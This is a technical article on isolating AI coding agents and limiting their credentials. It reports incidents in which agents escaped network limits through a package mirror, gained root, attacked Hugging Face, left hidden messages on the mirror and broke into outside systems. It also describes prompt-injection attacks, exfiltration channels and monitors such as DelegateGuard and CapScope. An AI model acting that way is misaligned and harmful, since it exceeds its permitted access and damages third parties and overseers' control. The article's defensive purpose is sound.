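An agent that can't open a connection to the internet may still be able to send data out through DNS. To look up an outside name, the cluster's DNS service may contact a server that belongs to the domain's owner. An attacker who owns the domain can read the name in the query, which can be long enough to hold an API key. The policy above allows these queries because it lets the agent ask the cluster's DNS service about any name. The coding agent doesn't need to look up outside names, since the proxy looks up the model company's address. The agent's owner can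 therefore give it a DNS service that answers only for names inside the cluster and forwards no queries.

An agent can also attack a permitted service. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents exploited previously unknown flaws in a package mirror to reach the internet, then compromised parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's timeline, which Willison quotes, also describes the mirror as a permitted route out of the sandbox.

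Jason Keirstead, chief technology officer of the security company LangGuard AI, told The Stack that the sandboxed agents did not need access to a caching proxy. OpenAI says some of its workloads needed to install packages, and the coding agent does too. The coding agent's owner can copy approved packages into a store that has no internet access, so an agent that takes over the store can't reach the internet through it. Such a store is less convenient than a mirror that downloads missing packages on demand, because somebody has to add each new library before the agent can install it.

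The agents' access to the store should also be read-only. OpenAI's agents used the mirror as a message board, at first by writing files with the credentials they had been given. Later they found another way to leave messages there, so removing write permission makes such messaging harder but does not rule it out.

The mirror is a good candidate for a zone. On 19 July, OpenAI's agents used a known Linux kernel flaw to get from one of the mirror's containers to root on the host machine, then moved into connected systems. OpenAI says this activity did not contribute to the attack on Hugging Face. A separate kernel would probably have stopped the agents from taking over the host that way, but they would still have had whatever network access and credentials the mirror had.

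### Which boundaries failed in 2026

OpenAI's agents got past a network restriction. In incidents at two other organisations, agents already had an open connection to the internet.

In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic reports that Claude models broke into the systems of three organisations during six of the 141,006 test runs it reviewed. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the test machines connected. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* describes 19 unauthorised actions by agents on the live internet, some aimed at real people, in 10 of 122 runs.

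| Organisation | Isolation around the agent | Connection to the internet |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Two agents became root on the virtual machine around their sandbox | Blocked, but reachable through the package mirror |
| Anthropic | Not broken | Open by mistake |
| AISI | Not broken | Open on purpose |

Zones would not have prevented the incidents at Anthropic or AISI. AISI's agents already ran in virtual machines, and none tried to escape. Staff had allowed internet access so that the agents could download tools. AISI now requires a specific reason to grant that access. Anthropic found its incidents only in July, although the earliest dated from April. Neither Anthropic nor the partner that supplied the test environment had known about the open connection. A connection test from inside the environment would probably have revealed it.

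Anthropic attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding with its partner and to a misconfiguration, but does not identify the faulty setting. OpenAI's account leaves unclear whether its agents had to break out of their sandboxes to reach the internet. Agents had reached it through the mirror by 26 May, and in the July incident they had internet access on 8 July, a day before two agents each gained root on a virtual machine. OpenAI describes this as root within the virtual machine, which is not the same as controlling the host. A zone might have kept those two agents from gaining root outside their own sandbox, but it would not have protected the mirror from their requests.

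Since then, OpenAI has treated isolation and network access as separate problems. It now requires high-risk code to run in virtual machines behind two independent layers of network rules, one at the sandbox and one in the surrounding cluster. The owner of the coding agent can do something similar by adding a cloud firewall that limits the agents' nodes to the destinations they need. The firewall will be less precise than each pod's policy, because it must also let the node download images and contact the Kubernetes API, but it still applies if an agent escapes its zone and deletes the node's rules.

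### Whether anyone can write an allowlist for an agent

Edera argues against listing an agent's permitted actions, then extends the argument to every kind of allowlist, telling readers, "You can't create allowlists." But later on the same page, it advises them to control egress with network policies. A network policy that denies by default is an allowlist, and the security reference architecture requires one.

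As with creating pods, the argument is weaker for most coding agents' network destinations than for their shell commands. The commands that update a project's libraries vary, but they contact only a few destinations. An owner can run the task once, see which connections the firewall blocked, and decide which ones the agent needs.

The University of Cambridge's *Isolating agentic AI coding tools with Docker Sandboxes* describes a trial of this approach. Each sandbox can initially reach only common development services. A project that needs more lists the extra domains in a small file beside its code, so a colleague can review each addition before it is merged. The trial shows that a team can maintain such a list as part of ordinary code review. The university calls the trial provisional and does not report how often missing domains interrupt the agents' work.

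If the list is kept beside the code, the agent may be able to edit it. A hijacked agent could add the attacker's domain in the same change as its library updates. The platform should take the list from the reviewed main branch, never from the agent's working copy, and reviewers should treat any new domain as a request for access.

Edera's argument is stronger for a research agent that has to read whatever websites a search turns up. No short list would cover them, and a site the agent can read may also be able to receive data from it. Edera repeats a warning from the security company Palo Alto Networks about agents that combine private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. A research agent needs the last two, so its owner should keep private data out of its zone and block its access to internal services.

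## Limiting what stolen credentials can do

A network policy limits which services the coding agent can contact, but the agent's credentials determine what it can do at each one. Most API keys and access tokens are bearer credentials, which a service accepts from anyone who presents them. The service checks that the token is genuine, unexpired and valid for the request, but it usually can't detect whether the request came from a zone, a container or an attacker's laptop. Giving the agent its own kernel therefore doesn't limit what an attacker can do with a stolen token.

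Some services also accept a credential only from certain network addresses, or require proof that the sender holds a matching private key. This makes a copied credential harder to use elsewhere, but it doesn't stop an attacker inside the zone, where requests come from an accepted address and root can use the private key.

### Theft, copying and misuse in place

An attacker in the agent's zone might steal a neighbour's secrets, copy out the agent's own secrets, or misuse the agent's secrets without copying them out. A zone largely blocks theft from neighbours, even by an attacker with a kernel exploit. The exceptions are side channels, hypervisor flaws, pods that share the zone, and access that somebody granted, such as a host directory or permission to read secrets through Kubernetes.

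A zone doesn't hide the agent's own key from root. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026), a study of multi-agent systems, describes token theft and replay, in which an attacker takes a bearer credential from an agent or tool and uses it elsewhere. Egress rules make it harder to copy a key out of the zone, but a key is short enough to hide in a test file, which the platform then exports with the finished change.

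An attacker can misuse a credential without copying it. *Delegation Without Trust* treats this as a separate threat, the confused deputy, in which injected text manipulates an agent into using its legitimate authority for the attacker. The request goes from the expected machine to an approved service with a valid token. Anthropic warns that the log then shows only a successful, authorised call, so investigators may find no sign of the attack.

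### Edera's conflicting advice on API keys

In August 2026, Edera's introductory page on agent sandboxing still showed the model company's API key being passed to the agent as an environment variable. In its security reference architecture, Edera tells operators not to project Kubernetes secrets into pods for high-value credentials, including API keys. In November, Edera still recommended in its hardening guide that agents fetch API keys at run time instead. The introductory page conflicts with the other two documents, and Edera doesn't explain when each approach applies.

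The warning is the better guide for production. The introductory example is good enough for a short trial if the key has a low spending limit and the owner deletes it afterwards. The hardened agent example in the reference architecture avoids the problem by containing no key, but it doesn't explain how the agent will reach its model.

Edera's main concern is the directory in the control domain that holds every active zone's mounted secrets in plain text. An ordinary Kubernetes node keeps mounted secrets in a file system held in memory, but Edera's wording suggests that its copies may be ordinary files on disk. If so, an image of the node's disk, such as one an operator makes after a suspected escape, would also contain the secrets. Running `findmnt -T` on one of these files shows which kind of file system holds it.

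A credential in an environment variable reaches the zone through the workload specification, so it may never appear in that directory. It is no safer, because every command the agent starts inherits it by default. It is also easier to overlook, because the audit command in the hardening guide lists only secrets that pods mount as volumes and would miss the key in Edera's introductory example. The command can also stop with an error at a pod that has no volumes, before it has checked the rest. An operator should also search each container's `env` and `envFrom` fields.

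### A 90-day token and a one-hour token

The coding agent doesn't need a repository token if the platform collects its changes. Some owners will still want the agent to push its own branches. Suppose the owner can issue either a token that works for 90 days on 40 repositories or one that works for an hour on a single repository. Multiplying time by the number of repositories gives

90 days × 24 hours × 40 repositories = 86,400 repository-hours,

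compared with one repository-hour for the smaller token. Of that 86,400-fold reduction, a factor of 2,160 comes from the shorter lifetime and a factor of 40 from the narrower scope. How much each factor helps depends on what the attacker does.

| What the attacker does | 90-day token | One-hour token |
|---|---|---|
| Finds the token in an old log a week later | Can use up to 40 repositories | Can use none |
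| Controls the agent and acts at once | Can use up to 40 repositories | Can use one |
| Controls the agent for eight hours while the platform renews its token | Can use up to 40 repositories | Can use one for eight hours |
| Adds a back door to the agent's own repository | Needs one commit | Needs one commit |

The ratio doesn't measure how much damage an attacker can do in an hour. An attacker can push a harmful commit in seconds, and the commit stays in the repository after the token expires. Copying private source code can be almost as quick. A ten-minute token would improve the ratio sixfold without preventing either attack. An attacker might also use the hour to gain longer-lasting access, for example by registering a new key or changing a build script that runs with other secrets. The token should therefore exclude administrative rights and permission to change build workflows.

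*Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) gives an example of a harmful commit. A developer asks an agent to fix failing tests in an authentication module. A poisoned test file prints an official-looking note that a signing key has changed and the agent should replace it in the source code. The new key belongs to the attacker, who can use it to forge login tokens once the change is committed. A rule against reading secret files or contacting unknown addresses would not catch this, because the agent only edits an ordinary source file. The code host can limit the damage by letting the agent's access token push only to a separate branch and requiring human review before merging.

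Short-lived credentials are still useful. Cloudflare's *The Agent Access Model* points out that many agents exist only briefly, while the service accounts they might use often have keys with broad permissions that nobody replaces for long periods. Even within one task, an agent may keep access it no longer needs. *Lingering Authority* (2026) describes this problem and presents PORTICO, a system that withdraws temporary permissions when the subtask that justified them ends.

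Cancelling a task should also revoke its permissions. *DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) notes that a worker agent may start from a queue after the user has cancelled the main task, and can carry on if its token still works. In the paper's system, revoking a permission also revokes every permission derived from it. An owner whose tokens come from several services has to arrange this for each service, or the tokens will remain valid until they expire.

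### Workload identity and secrets fetched at run time

With workload identity, the platform confirms a program's identity, so the program doesn't need a stored password. In Kubernetes, the cluster signs a token that names the pod's service account. A cloud provider or secret store checks the signature and returns temporary credentials. Edera recommends this approach for cloud accounts and names Amazon's IRSA and Google's Workload Identity.

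Workload identity is an improvement because nobody has to create or protect a permanent cloud key, but it shows only which workload is making a request, not whether an attacker controls that workload. IRSA places a signed identity token in a file in the pod, although Edera says that IRSA mounts no credentials. An attacker with root access can read that file and exchange the token for cloud credentials, just as the agent would.

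The hardening guide also shows how to create a Kubernetes token that lasts an hour and names one audience, the service that should accept it. Other services should refuse the token, so the audience limits where a stolen copy works, though not what it can do there. Edera's sample command doesn't bind the token to a pod, so the token stays valid until it expires, even if the operator deletes the pod. Kubernetes does support binding a token to a pod, and a service that checks with the cluster will then reject the token once the pod is gone.

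Edera recommends that the agent fetch API keys from HashiCorp Vault, a secret store, while it runs. This keeps the keys out of the pod specification and the host's directory of mounted files. But the agent has to log in to Vault first, and AppRole, the login method Edera suggests, also needs a secret. An attacker with root may be able to log in the same way. If Vault allows only one login, the attacker can wait for the agent to fetch a key, then read it from memory. The egress policy also has to let the agent contact Vault.

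Edera says fetching secrets at run time limits exposure to the token's lifetime. That is true only when the credential the agent receives is itself short-lived. If Vault stores an ordinary API key and gives the agent a copy, the agent's Vault login may expire in an hour, but the copied key works until somebody revokes it.

### A credential broker outside the zone

A credential broker avoids this problem by never giving the agent the key. In the running case, the model proxy can be the broker. It holds the model company's key, adds it to each permitted request and returns the reply. The agent has only a session token, which the proxy accepts but the model company doesn't. If the proxy is reachable only from inside the cluster, an attacker who copies the token to another network can't use it there.

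Claude Cowork similarly keeps the user's credentials in the host computer's keychain and gives the virtual machine a token with limited permissions for each session. Revoking that token does not affect the user's own credentials. Anthropic argues that a credential that never enters the sandbox cannot be stolen from it, whether the cause is a careless user, an inventive model or an attacker. In the company's internal exercise of February 2026, Claude could not have sent out cloud credentials if they had been beyond its reach.

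The broker needs its own pod and zone, because a sidecar in the agent's pod can't hide the key from an attacker who controls the guest kernel.

A poorly configured broker can also leak the key. If the agent can choose the destination, it can have the broker send a request with the key attached to the attacker's server, so the owner should fix the destination for each key. Some services repeat parts of a request in their error messages, so the broker should also remove credentials from replies. In the running case, the broker needs to permit only calls to the chosen model, with a spending limit for each session, such as $20, to cap how much of the model budget a hijacked agent can waste.

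A broker is more useful if it checks the operation as well as the destination. Biometric Update's *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents* describes OpenShell, Nvidia's software for running agents, which can let an agent read from a service but not write to it. Nvidia tested this by having agents try to gain write access to a protected GitHub repository in ten 30-minute sessions and two 2-hour sessions. An AI reviewer made 416 decisions and wrongly approved one malformed proposal that included write access. OpenShell rejected the resulting policy before it took effect, and the agents wrote nothing to the repository. This supports putting a fixed check behind an AI reviewer, but Nvidia was testing its own product, and for only nine hours.

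Microsoft took a similar approach with Azure SRE Agent. Jaloza (2026), in *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment*, explains that human review limited the agent's autonomy, while standing credentials preserved that autonomy but increased the risk. As a compromise, Microsoft moved control from the model to the software around it.

A broker concentrates risk. An attacker who takes over a broker that serves 30 agents may get the keys for all of them, and any of those agents can send the broker hostile input. The owner can reduce the potential loss by running separate brokers for the most valuable keys.

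### Edera's bounded authorities

On 5 November 2026, Edera (2026) announced a product called Object Capability Bounded Authority and promised "credential-free access". Edera's *Bounded Authority for AI Agents* contrasts two ways to give a program power. With ambient authority, a program's power comes from where or how it runs. For example, an agent can use any GitHub token in its environment. With object capabilities, a program's power comes only from the references it holds. Edera gives the example of replacing a GitHub token, which might give access to several repositories, with a reference that permits writing to only one.

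GitHub still expects an ordinary credential, so some service outside the zone has to hold one and make the request. For outside services, a bounded authority is therefore a kind of credential broker with a very narrow interface. The zone holds no reusable secret for an attacker to steal. If protect-daemon checks which zone is using a capability, as it does for SPIRE, an attacker with root in the zone could use the capability but couldn't simply copy it to a laptop and use it there.

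Edera also describes capabilities as transferable. A buyer should ask whether a compromised zone can pass a capability to another zone, and whether revoking a capability also revokes any that a workload derived from it.

Edera has shipped object capabilities for SPIRE behind a feature flag, but the announcement doesn't show that an operator can install a GitHub capability today. As of 17 November, Edera's hardening guide didn't mention bounded authorities and still recommended Vault for API keys. Planning for an ordinary broker is safer until release notes or documentation cover the capability an owner needs.

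### When an agent misuses authority it legitimately holds

The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *Delegated Authority Evaluations v1.0 Preview* argues that systems can rule out confused deputies only if they combine the choice of resource with the permission to use it. Combining them works for the original form of the problem, which Norm Hardy described in a 1988 article. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026), a paper on confused deputies in agent software, cites Hardy's article.

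In Hardy's example, a compiler had permission to write to a protected directory that held a file of billing records. A user who had no permission to change that file named it as the destination for the compiler's debugging output, and the compiler overwrote the records. In a capability system, the user would have had to give the compiler a reference to the file, and the user had none.

The coding agent already has permission to write to its repository, so an attacker who uses prompt injection only has to get it to write something harmful, and doesn't need to supply a reference. A narrower capability limits which repository the attacker can damage, but it allows harmful changes to that repository as well as good ones.

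Tran-Truong and colleagues tested such checks with DelegateGuard, a monitor that examines each request outside the language model. It checks that the right agent holds the permission, that the permission is still active, and that it covers the purpose, operation, type of data and destination. Two open models proposed the attacker's action in 42 and 44 of 45 poisoned tasks, and DelegateGuard blocked every one. In a separate test of 90 longer conversations, it only reduced the leakage rate, from 0.844 to 0.20, though the agents still completed all their tasks.

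Tran-Truong and colleagues also prove that if a monitor ignores the content and quantity of data, it cannot prevent leaks to a permitted destination that outsiders can see. Suppose an agent working on an undisclosed flaw may post comments on a public repository. One comment contains a harmless correction and another reveals the flaw. If both have the same sender, purpose, operation, data label and destination, the monitor has to allow both or block both. Telling them apart requires checking each comment's content, or deciding separately which information the agent may release.

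Dividing authority among several agents helps in some cases. Bouras and colleagues built CapScope, which sets a task's permissions before any agent reads the repository's contents, then gives each agent only some of them. In the signing-key example, the agent that runs the tests reads the poisoned message but can't edit source code.

The CapScope tests used five Python repair tasks with injected text in five kinds of place, and ran each combination three times under four sets of rules. The injected action took effect in 3 of 75 runs with CapScope, compared with 33 to 47 under each of the other three sets of rules. CapScope completed 68 repairs and the others completed between 68 and 72, so the protection only slightly reduced completed work on these small tasks.

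CapScope assumes the attacker can't alter the program that checks permissions. An attacker with root in the agent's zone could alter that program if it ran there, so it should run outside the zone. The checks don't replace a sandbox. An agent with permission to run the test suite also runs whatever code the tests import, and CapScope doesn't inspect what that code does.

In the running example, one zone could run the tests while an agent in another edited the source. The editing agent would still need to read the repository and have permission to change the code. A comment or document in the repository might contain malicious instructions to add a back door. If the agent followed them, every permission check could pass, and it would be up to the person reviewing the change to notice the back door.
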